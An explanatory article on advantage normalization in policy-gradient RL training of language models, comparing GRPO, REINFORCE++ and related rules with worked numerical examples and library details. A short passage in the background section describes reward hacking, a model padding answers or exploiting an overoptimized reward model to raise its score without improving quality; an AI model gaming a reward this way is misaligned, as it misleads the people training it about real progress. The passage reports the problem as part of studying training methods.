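# Batch-wide or per-prompt advantage normalization in REINFORCE-style RLHF

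## Background: rewards, baselines and advantages

Advantage normalization is a step in training language models by reinforcement learning, which updates a model's parameters to make high-scoring actions more frequent. A language model's action is the response it writes to a prompt, and a scorer gives that response a number called the reward. The training program converts the reward into an advantage by subtracting an average and, in most recipes, dividing by a standard deviation. This conversion is called normalization. The advantage then multiplies the gradient of the response's log-probability. A positive advantage makes the response more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and a larger magnitude produces a larger update.

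Developers disagree about which average and standard deviation to use. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, computes both over a group, meaning the G responses the model wrote to one prompt in one training step. In *REINFORCE++*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compute them over the batch, meaning all N responses to all prompts in that step, and argue that this avoids bias, overfitting and reward hacking. Both methods build on REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm.

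### From a reward to a gradient

Training on rewards begins after the model has learned to continue text from a huge corpus and to imitate example answers, so it can already write a plausible response to most prompts. Each training step draws some prompts, samples new responses from the model, scores them, adjusts the parameters, and discards the responses.

Write x for the prompt, y for the response and π(y|x) for the probability that the model, with its current parameters, gives to that response. The goal is to raise the average reward J = E[R(x,y)], where E is the average over prompts and over the responses that the model samples. Ordinary neural-network training would differentiate the score itself, but a human judgment or a test suite has no usable derivative. The way round this is an identity from calculus: the gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π. Hence, for one prompt,

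∇J = Σ R(x,y) ∇π(y|x) = Σ π(y|x) R(x,y) ∇log π(y|x) = E[R(x,y) ∇log π(y|x)],

where the sums run over all possible responses. The last expression is an average over the model's own responses, so a program can estimate it by sampling some and averaging. It never needs to know how the reward came about. The remaining factor, ∇log π(y|x), is the direction in parameter space that makes the response more likely, and it is cheap to compute, because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (the word fragments that the model emits one at a time). This is the policy gradient, "policy" being the field's word for the model in training, and Ronald Williams published the estimator in 1992 under the name REINFORCE.

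The REINFORCE gradient estimate is correct on average but very noisy in any one step. If every reward lies between 10 and 11, for example, every sampled response gets a strong upward push, including the bad ones. Better responses gain probability only because their push is slightly stronger and the probabilities must sum to one.

### Why subtracting a baseline is free

The remedy is a baseline, a reference value b that the program subtracts from the reward before using it. The subtraction leaves the expected gradient unchanged as long as b does not depend on the response:

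E[b ∇log π(y|x)] = b Σ π(y|x) ∇log π(y|x) = b Σ ∇π(y|x)

= b ∇ Σ π(y|x) = b ∇1 = 0.

Subtracting a baseline from the reward does not change the expected gradient. The probabilities of all responses to a prompt sum to one for any parameters, so the gradient of that sum is zero, and multiplying it by a constant baseline still gives zero. The baseline may depend on the prompt or on earlier training steps, but not on the response whose reward it offsets.

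A small example shows how subtracting a baseline can reduce variance. A model with one parameter chooses between two responses, each with probability ½. Increasing the parameter slightly raises the log-probability of the first response at rate ½ and lowers that of the second at the same rate. The first response earns a reward of 11 and the second earns 10. Without a baseline, a single sample gives a gradient estimate of 5.5 or −5, and the average of the two is the correct value, 0.25. With a baseline of 10.5, the estimates become ½ × 0.5 and −½ × −0.5, which both equal 0.25, so the average is unchanged and the variance is zero. A poor baseline can increase the variance. With b = −10, the estimates are 10.5 and −10, about twice as far apart as with no baseline.

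A good baseline for a prompt is therefore close to the model's average reward on that prompt. The simplest candidate, a running average of all past rewards, ignores the prompt, so it does badly when some prompts are much harder than others. Most of the algorithms below are designed to give a better estimate.

### Two kinds of reward

In chat training, the reward usually comes from a reward model, a second network trained on human preferences. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a request to explain opportunity cost, where clarity, completeness and helpfulness all matter and there is no answer key. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the network learns scores r such that the probability of preferring response 1 to response 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and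 1. The scores are continuous, and the reward model's training depends only on their differences within a prompt. Adding 5 to every score for one prompt would not change any predicted preference, so this procedure does not guarantee that a score of 3 on a request for a poem means the same as a score of 3 on a medical question.

In reasoning training the reward is usually verifiable, meaning that an automatic checker compares the final answer with the known one, or runs the model's code against tests, and returns 1 or 0. For example, if a prompt asks for the sum of the primes below 20, a response earns 1 if its final answer is 77. Some set-ups give partial credit for passing some of the tests, but 0/1 rewards are standard. With 0/1 rewards, a 1 means "correct" on every prompt, but prompts differ in their solve rate p, the probability that the current model answers a given prompt correctly.

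Much of the dispute over normalization comes from the difference between 0/1 rewards and reward-model scores. With 0/1 rewards, a group's average determines its standard deviation: if a share q of the responses is correct, the standard deviation is √(q(1−q)). Often every response in a group gets the same reward, which makes the standard deviation zero. At a solve rate of 0.9, this happens in 43% of groups of eight. With a reward model, responses rarely get exactly the same score, and the average doesn't determine the spread of scores within a group. That spread may reflect real differences in quality or only the scorer's noise. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore has different effects in the two settings, and results from one are weak evidence about the other.

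Reward models are also more prone to reward hacking than checkers of mathematical answers. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure, as when a reward model favours long answers and the language model learns to pad. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath et al., 2024) describes a 2022 experiment that showed this. Anthropic split its preference data in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, optimized the language model against one and scored the results with the other. The two scores agreed early on but diverged at high reward, where the reward model used in training scored the outputs too highly. Larger reward models were more robust. To limit reward hacking, DeepSeek used no neural reward models in the first reinforcement-learning stages of its reasoning model R1, and added them only in a later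 stage for helpfulness and safety.

Overfitting to training prompts is different from reward hacking. When a model overfits, its reward on the training prompts rises and its responses to them are correct, but its performance on new prompts stays flat or falls. Overfitting can be detected only by testing on new prompts, where the same checker is sufficient, whereas a better judge can reveal reward hacking even on the training prompts. Claims about REINFORCE++ involve both problems, so the distinction matters when evaluating an experiment.

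### PPO, and why developers dropped the critic

The standard algorithm for chat models used to be PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), which adds three things to REINFORCE.

One is a critic, a further network that predicts, at each token, how much reward the response will finally earn. Its prediction acts as a learned baseline. Another is clipping. PPO often takes several gradient steps on the same responses, and it tracks the ratio ρ between the probability that the updated model gives a token and the probability that the sampling model gave it. For a token with advantage A it maximizes

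min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε) A),

where ε is a small number such as 0.2 and "clip" confines ρ to the range between the two bounds. Once a token's probability has already moved by more than ε in the direction the advantage calls for, the expression goes flat and the token gets no further push. GRPO and REINFORCE++ both keep this device. As Lambert points out, many language-model runs take only one gradient step per batch, and there ρ is still 1 and clipping never acts.

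The third addition, in chat training, is a penalty on the KL divergence from the starting model, π₀, which is kept as a frozen copy. The divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over responses from the current model, π, and it is zero when the two models agree. The training program subtracts β times this logarithm from each response's reward, where β sets the strength of the penalty. For example, a response that is ten times as likely under π as under π₀ loses 2.3β. The penalty limits reward hacking because degenerate text that a reward model wrongly scores highly tends to be text that the starting model would almost never write. A large divergence doesn't prove hacking, however, since a model can also change a lot and improve. Reasoning recipes often omit the penalty.

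PPO's critic is typically as large as the language model and trains alongside it, so PPO may need four networks in memory: the model, its frozen copy, the reward model and the critic. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) examined whether chat training benefits from the critic. PPO's λ setting controls how much the advantage relies on the critic's intermediate predictions. At λ = 1, the program uses the actual final reward and the critic serves only as a baseline; lower values reduce noise but add bias. On a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, the reward fell steadily as λ fell from 1 to 0. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it did no harm. Their explanation is that a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens, so the large, destabilizing updates that PPO guards against in games and robotics seldom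 occur.

They then compared whole algorithms by win rate, with GPT-4 standing in for human judges. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the Llama model's responses beat the reference answers 32.0% of the time after PPO and 55.3% after REINFORCE with a running-average baseline and no critic. That gap overstates REINFORCE's advantage. The PPO model's responses averaged only 16.5 tokens, which looks more like a failed run than a fair sample of the method, and a variant that kept the critic but dropped clipping and set λ to 1 reached 52.3%. On a summarization task, this variant scored 70.4% and REINFORCE 70.7%. The results support the modest conclusion that the critic's benefit did not justify the memory it used. They settle nothing about reward hacking, which the researchers left to later work.

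### Baselines without a critic

Without a critic, an algorithm can still estimate the expected reward on a prompt by generating more than one response to it. ReMax generates one additional response greedily, always choosing the most likely token, and subtracts its reward from the reward of the sampled response. The greedy response does not depend on the sampled one, so the baseline identity holds. The additional response is used only as a baseline, and with 0/1 rewards it is a crude one. If the greedy answer is right, a correct sample gets an advantage of 0 and a wrong one gets −1. If the greedy answer is wrong, a correct sample gets +1 and a wrong one gets 0.

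RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) puts every response to use. It samples a group and gives each response, as its baseline, the mean reward of the others:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (1/(G−1)) Σ rⱼ, summing over j ≠ i.

If one response in a group of four is correct, it gets an advantage of 1 and each of the others gets −1/3. The responses are drawn independently, so the other rewards don't depend on response i and the estimate is exactly unbiased. In the comparison by Ahmadian and colleagues, RLOO with groups of four reached 64.1% on the dialogue data and 77.9% on summarization, the best result on both for the types of model used.

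The baseline can be the mean reward of the whole group, including the response's own reward, even though a baseline normally must not depend on the response. Subtracting this mean gives the RLOO advantage times (G−1)/G (in the example, 3/4 and −1/4), and a constant factor changes only the length of the step. To compute advantages, Dr. GRPO, a later variant of GRPO, only subtracts this mean.

GRPO also divides the centred rewards by the group's standard deviation. The baseline identity does not justify this step, because the divisor depends on the rewards it rescales. Researchers disagree about whether the resulting estimate should be called biased and whether it matters.

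### What to subtract and what to divide by

Every rule in this family has the form A = (r − b)/s, and the baseline b can be chosen independently of the normalizer s. The baseline can be a running average, a greedy response's reward, the group mean or the batch mean. The normalizer can be the group's standard deviation, the batch's, or 1. Wang and colleagues catalogue the two as separate design decisions, and recent models use different combinations. OLMo 3, an open model, uses the group mean without normalization, while Magistral, from the French company Mistral, also uses the group mean but divides by a standard deviation over the minibatch, the set of responses in one gradient computation.

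Subtraction determines the sign of each advantage, and so whether the update raises or lowers that response's probability. Dividing by a positive s changes only the advantage's size. If s is the same for the whole batch, dividing by it resembles changing the learning rate, the size of the optimizer's steps. If s differs between prompts, it changes how much weight each prompt gets, and so which problems the model learns most from.

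The most common comparison in the literature, plain REINFORCE++ against GRPO, changes both the baseline b and the divisor s. REINFORCE++ computes both from the batch and GRPO computes both from the group, so a difference in results cannot be attributed to the divisor alone. Hu and colleagues also propose REINFORCE++ with baseline, which subtracts the group mean before normalizing over the batch. Comparing this version with GRPO comes much closer to isolating the effect of the standard deviation.

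## What REINFORCE++ and GRPO each compute

GRPO, mean-centring alone, plain REINFORCE++ and REINFORCE++ with baseline compute different advantages from the same rewards. A batch of four prompts, A to D, with eight responses each, is enough to compare them. A checker scores each response 1 or 0, and the model gets one response right on A, four on B, seven on C and all eight on D. The calculations leave out the KL penalty until the rules have been defined.

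### GRPO and mean-centring only

For a group of G responses with rewards r₁ to r_G, GRPO computes the group's mean, its standard deviation and then each advantage:

r̄ = (1/G) Σ rⱼ

s = √((1/G) Σ (rⱼ − r̄)²)

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (s + δ),

where δ is a tiny constant, such as 0.000001, that prevents division by zero. On prompt A the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875) = 0.331. The one correct response therefore gets 0.875/0.331 = +2.65, and each wrong one gets −0.125/0.331 = −0.38. On B the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Prompt C mirrors A, with +0.38 for a correct response and −2.65 for the wrong one. On D every reward equals the mean, so all eight advantages are zero and the prompt has no effect on the reward part of the update.

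Every token in a response gets that response's advantage, which the loss multiplies by PPO's clipped ratio. GRPO's KL penalty is a separate term in the loss and is not used to compute r̄ or s.

Mean-centring alone skips the division by the standard deviation, leaving Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄. Prompt A then gives +0.875 and −0.125, B gives ±0.5, C gives +0.125 and −0.875, and D gives zero again. verl, an open-source training library from ByteDance, computes both rules in one function, with a switch that turns off the division. verl's standard deviation divides the sum of squares by G − 1 instead of G, which makes every GRPO advantage about 6% smaller in groups of eight and 29% smaller in groups of two. The factor is the same for all prompts, so it matters only when comparing two packages at the same learning rate.

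### Plain REINFORCE++

Plain REINFORCE++ works on tokens from the start. The response's score r arrives at its last token, and every token pays a KL penalty of β times kₜ, where kₜ is log(π/π₀) for that token alone. In the formula of Hu and colleagues, each token is then credited with the score minus its own penalty and all later ones:

Rₜ = r − β (kₜ + kₜ₊₁ + … + k_T),

where T is the last token. Suppose a correct response has three tokens with k equal to 2, 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. The first token gets 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and the other two get 0.9. A token doesn't pay for divergence that came before it, because it had no influence on that.

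The program then takes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of these values over the whole batch and sets

Aₜ = (Rₜ − μ)/σ.

Without the KL penalty, the example batch has 20 correct responses out of 32, so μ = 0.625 and σ = √(0.625 × 0.375) = 0.484. Every correct response gets an advantage of +0.77 and every wrong one gets −1.29, whichever prompt it answers. The single failure on C gets the same advantage as each of the seven failures on A. All eight responses to D get +0.77, even though D has no wrong responses to compare them with. Because the rule ignores which prompt a response answers, it works with one response per prompt.

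Hu and colleagues recommend scoring responses −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1 when using this variant with verifiable rewards. Without a KL penalty, the choice doesn't change the advantages, because batch normalization cancels any shift or positive rescaling that applies to all rewards. The example batch yields +0.77 and −1.29 under either scheme. The choice can matter when there is a KL penalty, because doubling the gap between the two scores halves the penalty's weight relative to the rewards.

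### REINFORCE++ with baseline

The other variant samples several responses per prompt, subtracts the group mean, and then divides by a standard deviation that it takes over the centred rewards of all N responses:

Ãᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

Aᵢ = Ãᵢ / std(Ã₁, …, Ã_N).

The centred rewards already average zero in each group, so subtracting the batch mean changes nothing if each response counts once. In the example, the squared centred rewards sum to 0.875 on A, 2 on B, 0.875 on C and 0 on D. They total 3.75 and average 0.117 over the 32 responses, so the standard deviation is 0.342. Dividing the centred rewards by this standard deviation gives the last column below. Each cell shows the advantage of a correct response, then of a wrong one.

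| Prompt (correct of 8) | GRPO | Mean-centring only | REINFORCE++ | REINFORCE++ with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1) | +2.65 / −0.38 | +0.875 / −0.125 | +0.77 / −1.29 | +2.56 / −0.37 |
| B (4) | +1 / −1 | +0.5 / −0.5 | +0.77 / −1.29 | +1.46 / −1.46 |
| C (7) | +0.38 / −2.65 | +0.125 / −0.875 | +0.77 / −1.29 | +0.37 / −2.56 |
| D (8) | 0 / none | 0 / none | +0.77 / none | 0 / none |

The baseline variant multiplies the mean-centred rewards by 2.92 on all four prompts. GRPO multiplies them by 3.02 on A and C but by 2 on B, so it gives B less weight than the baseline variant does.

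Hu and colleagues used the baseline variant of REINFORCE++ to train a model on competition mathematics with a code tool. The model often failed every attempt at a problem, and they found that subtracting the group mean was crucial for stable training. With the example's batch statistics, plain REINFORCE++ gives all eight responses to such a problem an advantage of −1.29, which makes each of them less likely. Subtracting the group mean makes their advantages zero.

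The training library ms-swift has a batch setting for GRPO that is easy to confuse with this variant, and its page on the method of Hu and colleagues contrasts the two. Both subtract the group mean, but the GRPO setting divides by the standard deviation of the raw rewards (0.484 in the example) instead of the centred rewards (0.342). The correct response to A therefore gets +1.81 instead of +2.56. The raw standard deviation is larger because it also includes the differences in average reward between prompts. Within one step, the two rules differ only in the size of the update, but the ratio between the sizes changes as the solve rates change.

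### Counting tokens or responses

In the worked figures, each response counts once, but library code may count each token once. *Source code for verl.utils.torch_functional*, from nano-verl's copy of the larger verl library, contains the function that both REINFORCE++ variants call to normalize advantages. It computes the mean and variance over all the tokens that the mask selects, so a 1,000-token response has twice the influence of a 500-token one.

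Suppose that in the example batch every correct response has 500 tokens and every wrong one has 1,000. Correct responses then contribute 10,000 of the 22,000 tokens, and the batch mean falls from 0.625 to 0.455. Plain REINFORCE++ therefore gives tokens in correct responses an advantage of +1.10 instead of +0.77, and tokens in wrong responses −0.91 instead of −1.29.

In the baseline variant, the token-weighted mean of the centred rewards is −0.085 instead of zero because the wrong responses are longer. Subtracting this mean raises every advantage, and the eight responses to D get +0.25 each where the formula gives zero. Responses to a prompt on which every response failed would also get a small positive advantage. If the correct responses were longer, the advantages in both cases would be negative. When all responses to a prompt get the same reward, their advantages are therefore exactly zero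 under GRPO, but only approximately zero under this implementation of REINFORCE++ with baseline.

The two variants also treat the KL penalty differently in verl. The plain variant keeps a separate value for each token, as in the formula for Rₜ. The baseline variant sums the rewards and penalties over the whole response and gives every token the same advantage, so divergence at the first token lowers the advantage of even the last.

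### Where the KL penalty enters

The strength of the KL penalty depends on where it is applied. If the program subtracts the penalty from the reward, normalization rescales it along with the rest of the reward. Dividing by a standard deviation of 0.484 multiplies the penalty's coefficient β by 2.1, and dividing by 0.342 multiplies it by 2.9. These multipliers change during training as the standard deviation changes. If the penalty is in the loss instead, its coefficient stays at β.

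Putting the penalty in the reward can cause more trouble with GRPO's rule. Suppose all eight responses in a group are correct, but the penalty takes 0.001 from seven of them and 0.002 from the eighth. The standard deviation of the rewards is then only 0.00033, and GRPO's division by it gives the seven +0.38 and the eighth −2.65, almost exactly the values it would assign if the eighth were wrong. Mean-centring alone gives the eighth −0.0009, and the baseline variant, which divides by the example's 0.342, gives it −0.0026. GRPO as DeepSeek defined it avoids the problem by keeping the penalty in the loss.

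Packages differ on where they put the penalty. ms-swift's page describes putting it in the reward as the original implementation of REINFORCE++. Hu and colleagues ran their tool-use experiments on OpenRLHF. The default recipe in that library's *RL Training Guide* uses REINFORCE++ with baseline and puts the penalty in the loss.

### Three estimators of the KL divergence

A program can't sum over all possible tokens cheaply, so it estimates the divergence from the tokens that the model sampled. With x = π₀/π for one sampled token, the usual estimators are

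k1 = −log x

k2 = ½ (log x)²

k3 = x − 1 − log x.

Averaged over tokens from the current model, k1 and k3 equal the KL divergence exactly, and k2 approximates it when the two models are close. k3 also has the advantage of never being negative. But the estimators rank differently by their gradients, which are what training uses.

k1 is useless as a loss because its gradient is a constant times ∇log π, which averages to zero for the same reason that subtracting a baseline doesn't bias the policy gradient. OpenRLHF therefore recommends using k1 only inside the reward, and k2 or k3 as a separate loss.

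The gradient of k2 is −log x ∇log π, and its average over the model's own tokens is the gradient of the KL divergence. Putting k1 in the reward contributes the same coefficient, so k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss are close substitutes. They differ because the loss term penalizes a token only for its own ratio, while the reward term also penalizes it for the ratios of later tokens.

The gradient of k3 is (1 − x) ∇log π. Since log x ≈ x − 1 when x is near 1, k3 behaves like k2 early in training, but their gradients diverge as the model drifts. If the starting model finds a token ten times as likely as the current model does, then x = 10, and k2 pushes the token's probability up with a coefficient of 2.3β, while k3 uses 9β. If the current model has instead made a token ten times as likely, k2 pushes its probability down with a coefficient of 2.3β, while k3 uses only 0.9β. Hu and colleagues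 call k3 biased because of this mismatch.

The mismatch has a simple interpretation. Averaging k3's gradient over the model's own tokens gives

E[(1 − x) ∇log π] = 0 − Σ π (π₀/π) ∇log π = −Σ π₀ ∇log π,

which is the gradient of the divergence in the opposite direction, from the starting model to the current one. That divergence penalizes the model heavily for abandoning tokens it used to favour and lightly for taking up new ones. A GRPO run with k3 and a REINFORCE++ run with k2 therefore restrain the model differently even when β is the same. How much this matters depends on β. The default recipe in OpenRLHF sets it to 0.00001, too small for the choice of estimator to count for much beside advantages near 1. Its general default is 0.01, a thousand times larger.

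### Other settings that change with the rule

The number of responses per prompt often changes together with the normalization rule. RLinf, another open-source training framework, gives a sample configuration for each variant in its REINFORCE++ guide. The plain variant uses 8,192 prompts with one response each, and the baseline variant uses 512 prompts with 16 responses each. Both batches contain 8,192 responses, but the plain variant's has 16 times as many prompts. That variety of prompts could explain better generalization in the plain run, and having only one attempt per prompt could explain slower learning on a hard problem.

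GRPO's formula doesn't work with a single response per prompt, because the mean reward is that response's own reward. In that case verl sets the mean to 0 and the standard deviation to 1, so the advantage is the raw reward, with no baseline. OpenRLHF requires more than one response per prompt for GRPO, RLOO and REINFORCE++ with baseline.

The default OpenRLHF recipe discards unanimous groups, using a filter in the style of DAPO, a 2025 training recipe. Removing D from the example doesn't change GRPO's advantages on the other prompts, but it does change the baseline variant's. The sum of squares stays the same but is averaged over 24 responses instead of 32, so the standard deviation rises from 0.342 to 0.395 and the advantage of the correct response to A falls from +2.56 to +2.21.

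Implementations also differ in how they average the loss over tokens, which changes each response's weight after normalization. verl can average over all tokens in the batch, which gives longer responses more weight, or within each response first, which weights responses equally. GRPO's original loss averages within each response. Dr. GRPO removes both this division by length and the division by the standard deviation, so comparing it with GRPO tests two changes at once unless the experimenter uses the same averaging for both.

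RLinf's developers also leave out PPO's clipping, which they say can bias the gradient. Hu and colleagues keep it, with ε = 0.2 in their mathematics experiments. Clipping makes a difference only when a run takes several gradient steps on the same responses.

### How the REINFORCE++ paper changed

Hu and colleagues changed the paper's title and emphasis during 2025. In January it was titled *A Simple and Efficient Approach for Aligning Large Language Models* and emphasized simplicity, stability and lower computational overhead than PPO. A later version was titled *An Efficient RLHF Algorithm with Robustness to Both Prompt and Reward Models*. By November the title was *Stabilizing Critic-Free Policy Optimization with Global Advantage Normalization*, and the argument centred on that normalization step.

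The November abstract also proposes plain REINFORCE++ for general chat training and the baseline variant for complex reasoning. It describes batch normalization as theoretically sound and "effectively unbiased", but the paper's limitations section describes the contribution as practical refinements rather than foundational theoretical innovation. Readers need both the date and the variant to tell which formula a citation of "REINFORCE++" refers to.

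## How dividing by each prompt's standard deviation reweights prompts

In the example batch, GRPO multiplies the mean-centred rewards by 3.02 on prompts A and C but by 2 on prompt B. When rewards are 0 or 1, we can calculate exactly how much these different multipliers change each prompt's share of the update.

### The update from one prompt

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, consider a prompt on which k of the G responses are correct, with at least one right and one wrong. The group's mean reward is k/G and its standard deviation is

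s = √(k(G−k)) / G.

GRPO then gives each correct response an advantage of (G−k)/(Gs) and each wrong one −k/(Gs). Write g₊ for the average of ∇log π(y|x) over the correct responses and g₋ for the average over the wrong ones. The prompt's update is

(1/G) Σ Aᵢ ∇log π(yᵢ|x) = (1/G) [k(G−k)/(Gs) g₊ − (G−k)k/(Gs) g₋]

= k(G−k)/(G²s) (g₊ − g₋) = s (g₊ − g₋),

because k(G−k)/G² is s². Mean-centring alone omits the 1/s, so its update is s²(g₊ − g₋). For a given group, both rules push the model in the same direction, towards the correct responses and away from the wrong ones, and differ only in how hard they push.

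Prompt A has one correct response in eight, so its standard deviation s is 0.331. Prompt B has four in eight, so its s is 0.5. GRPO's factor for A is therefore 66% of its factor for B. With mean-centring alone, the ratio is 44% (0.109 against 0.25). Dividing by s brings the factors for unevenly and evenly split groups closer together.

The identity holds for any model and group size, provided rewards are 0 or 1. It covers the first gradient step on fresh responses, when PPO's clipping has no effect, and leaves out the KL penalty. Averaging the loss over each response's tokens, as GRPO's original loss does, changes g₊ and g₋ but not the factor in front of them.

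Compared with mean-centring alone, GRPO multiplies each prompt's update by 1/s. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) point out in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that popular optimizers such as AdamW make step size largely independent of the gradient's overall length. Differences in 1/s between prompts still matter because they change the direction of the combined update.

### The objective behind the weights

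In a large group, the share of correct responses is close to the solve rate p, so 1/s is close to 1/√(p(1−p)). This is 2 at p = 0.5, 3.3 at 0.1 or 0.9, and 4.6 at 0.05 or 0.95.

These weights amount to a different training objective. The solve rate is the sum of π(y|x) over all correct responses, so the log-derivative identity makes the average of ∇log π over correct responses equal to ∇p/p. The wrong responses have a total probability of 1−p, so their average is −∇p/(1−p). The expected difference is

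E[g₊ − g₋] = ∇p/p + ∇p/(1−p) = ∇p / (p(1−p)).

Mean-centring multiplies this by p(1−p), which leaves ∇p, the gradient of the solve rate itself. GRPO multiplies it by √(p(1−p)), which gives

∇p / √(p(1−p)) = ∇ [2 arcsin(√p)].

In large groups, mean-centring therefore maximizes the average solve rate, and GRPO maximizes the average of 2 arcsin(√p). Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025) published this result in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* and noted that Davis and Recht reached it independently.

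The arcsine function 2 arcsin(√p) rises from 0 at p = 0 to π at p = 1 and is steepest at the two ends. Raising a solve rate from 0.05 to 0.15 increases the function by 0.34, while raising the rate from 0.45 to 0.55 increases it by 0.20. Under mean-centring, both improvements count as 0.1.

Both functions increase with p, so both objectives reach their maximum when the model solves every prompt every time. Before then, they can favour different updates, because all prompts share the same parameters and an update that helps one may hurt another. Suppose an update would raise one prompt's solve rate from 0.05 to 0.10 and lower another's from 0.50 to 0.44. The average solve rate would fall from 0.275 to 0.27, so the update would lower mean-centring's objective. It would raise GRPO's objective, because there the first prompt gains 0.19 and the second loses 0.12.

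Statisticians have long used the arcsine function to stabilize variance. The share of correct responses in a group is a noisier estimate of the solve rate p when p is near 0.5 than when it is near 0 or 1. The arcsine transformation makes the noise about the same at every solve rate. Thrampoulidis and colleagues leave open whether this property makes training more stable.

The same method works for other rules. If a rule's update is ω(p)(g₊ − g₋) for some weighting function ω, then in large groups the rule maximizes the function whose slope is ω(p)/(p(1−p)). For example, some recipes multiply GRPO's advantages by the share of wrong responses. The slope is then 4.4 at p = 0.05, 1 at 0.5 and 0.2 at 0.95, so these recipes favour hard prompts over easy ones, which GRPO's division by the standard deviation alone does not do. The developers of the reasoning model Kimi 1.5 got a similar effect by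 sampling hard prompts more often.

### Which prompts gain weight

Two common descriptions of GRPO's division by the standard deviation need correcting. One is that it makes training concentrate on hard prompts, and the other is that it makes training concentrate on very hard and very easy prompts at the expense of medium ones. *Enhancing Multi-Modal LLMs Reasoning via Difficulty-Aware Group Normalization* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) states that a low standard deviation "overemphasizes the extreme samples" while training neglects the balanced ones.

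The weight 1/√(p(1−p)) is the same for solve rates p and 1−p, so it does not favor hard prompts over easy ones. A prompt that the model solves 95% of the time gets the same weight as one it solves 5% of the time.

GRPO's factor is s, which is largest when half the responses are correct, so dividing by the standard deviation doesn't make extreme prompts dominate. In large groups, s is 0.5 for a medium prompt (p = 0.5) and 0.22 for a hard one (p = 0.05). If g₊ − g₋ has about the same length on both prompts, the hard prompt's update is 44% as long as the medium one's, compared with 19% under mean-centring alone.

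The absolute advantages on prompt A add up to 5.3, against 8 on prompt B, even though the one correct response to A gets +2.65, more than any response to B. The other seven responses to A get only −0.38 each.

The two ways of measuring weight are consistent because they measure different things. Per unit of improvement in solve rate, GRPO gives more weight to prompts with p near 0 or 1 than to medium ones. But a given change to the model usually moves the solve rate less on those prompts, so they still contribute less to the update overall.

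Li and colleagues, who train vision-language models, propose sharing one standard deviation among prompts of similar difficulty. They judge difficulty by the visual complexity of the image and the model's confidence in its responses. Prompts in the same difficulty class have the same divisor, so their relative weights are the same as under mean-centring alone. The final rule includes GRPO's original advantage as one of three terms, so some of GRPO's reweighting remains.

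### Small groups weaken the effect

The arcsine result assumes large groups, but common group sizes are 8 and 16. A small group on a very hard prompt usually contains no correct response, and then the prompt gets no update.

For any mixed group, the expected value of g₊ − g₋ is still ∇p/(p(1−p)), so the exact average GRPO update is ∇p times a weight of E[s]/(p(1−p)). Here E[s] is the standard deviation averaged over all the groups the model might produce, with unanimous groups counted as zeros. The table shows this weight for groups of eight and for large groups. Mean-centring's weight is 0.875 in groups of eight and 1 in large groups, whatever the solve rate.

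| Solve rate | GRPO weight, large groups | GRPO weight, groups of 8 | Unanimous groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.86 | 0.8% |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 2.50 | 2.11 | 17% |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 4.59 | 2.47 | 66% |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 10.05 | 2.61 | 92% |

In large groups, a prompt with a solve rate of 0.05 gets 2.3 times the weight of a medium prompt, but in groups of eight it gets only 1.3 times. The weight also stops growing at the extremes. As p approaches 0, almost every mixed group has exactly one correct response, and the weight approaches √(G−1), which is 2.65 for groups of eight. A prompt can therefore get at most about 1.4 times the weight of a medium one in groups of eight, and about four times in groups of 64.

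Two GRPO runs with the same formula but different group sizes therefore put different relative weights on hard prompts. Bay and Yearick calculate that a prompt with p = 0.5 needs groups of 11 to get 95% of its large-group update, while a prompt with p = 0.05 needs groups of 69.

### Unanimous groups and DAPO's filter

The chance that all G responses get the same reward is pᴳ + (1−p)ᴳ. For a prompt with p = 0.05, this is 66% in groups of eight. Doubling the group size reduces it to 44% but requires generating twice as much text.

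DAPO addresses this with dynamic sampling. It samples more prompts than it needs, discards every group whose responses are all correct or all wrong, and trains on the rest. The discarded groups would contribute nothing under GRPO's rule, so the filter fills the batch with groups that do contribute.

How discarding groups affects the weights depends on what replaces them. If the program moves on to other prompts, the relative weights in the table stay the same, because a hard prompt still counts only when its group is mixed. If the program keeps redrawing the same prompt until it gets a mixed group, the weight at p = 0.05 rises from 2.47 to 7.35 in groups of eight, while the weight at p = 0.5 barely changes. Redrawing would reweight prompts far more than the division alone. Resampling unanimous groups also took 3.5 times as much sampling in Bay and Yearick's simulation of DAPO, with the extra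 samples concentrated on the easiest and hardest prompts.

*NGRPO* (2025) says the filter makes training more efficient and stable but wastes the all-wrong groups. An all-correct group needs little further training, but an all-wrong one contains eight attempts that the model should make less often. GRPO can't use them because the group has no better response to compare them with. A rule that compares each reward with a constant or the batch mean can use them.

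The share of unanimous groups also grows as training succeeds, because more prompts approach a solve rate of 1. Bay and Yearick compared their formula with the share of all-correct groups that DAPO's developers logged during a real run. Both curves rise and then level off below 100%, and the formula fitted the logged data with an R² of 0.92. But a generic saturating curve with two free parameters fitted better, with an R² of 0.98, so the match shows only that the formula is consistent with the data.

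### How much gradient moves on a real dataset

The practical effect depends on how many extreme prompts a training set contains. Bay and Yearick estimated it for Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 competition and textbook problems with published solve rates from 64 attempts per problem by Llama-3.1-8B. The model never solved 4.0% of the problems and always solved 7.2%.

In the large-group limit, extreme prompts (those with solve rates below 0.1 or above 0.9) supply 13.9% of the total gradient under mean-centring and 24.7% under GRPO. The share from prompts with solve rates between 0.4 and 0.6 falls from 22.8% to 17.5%.

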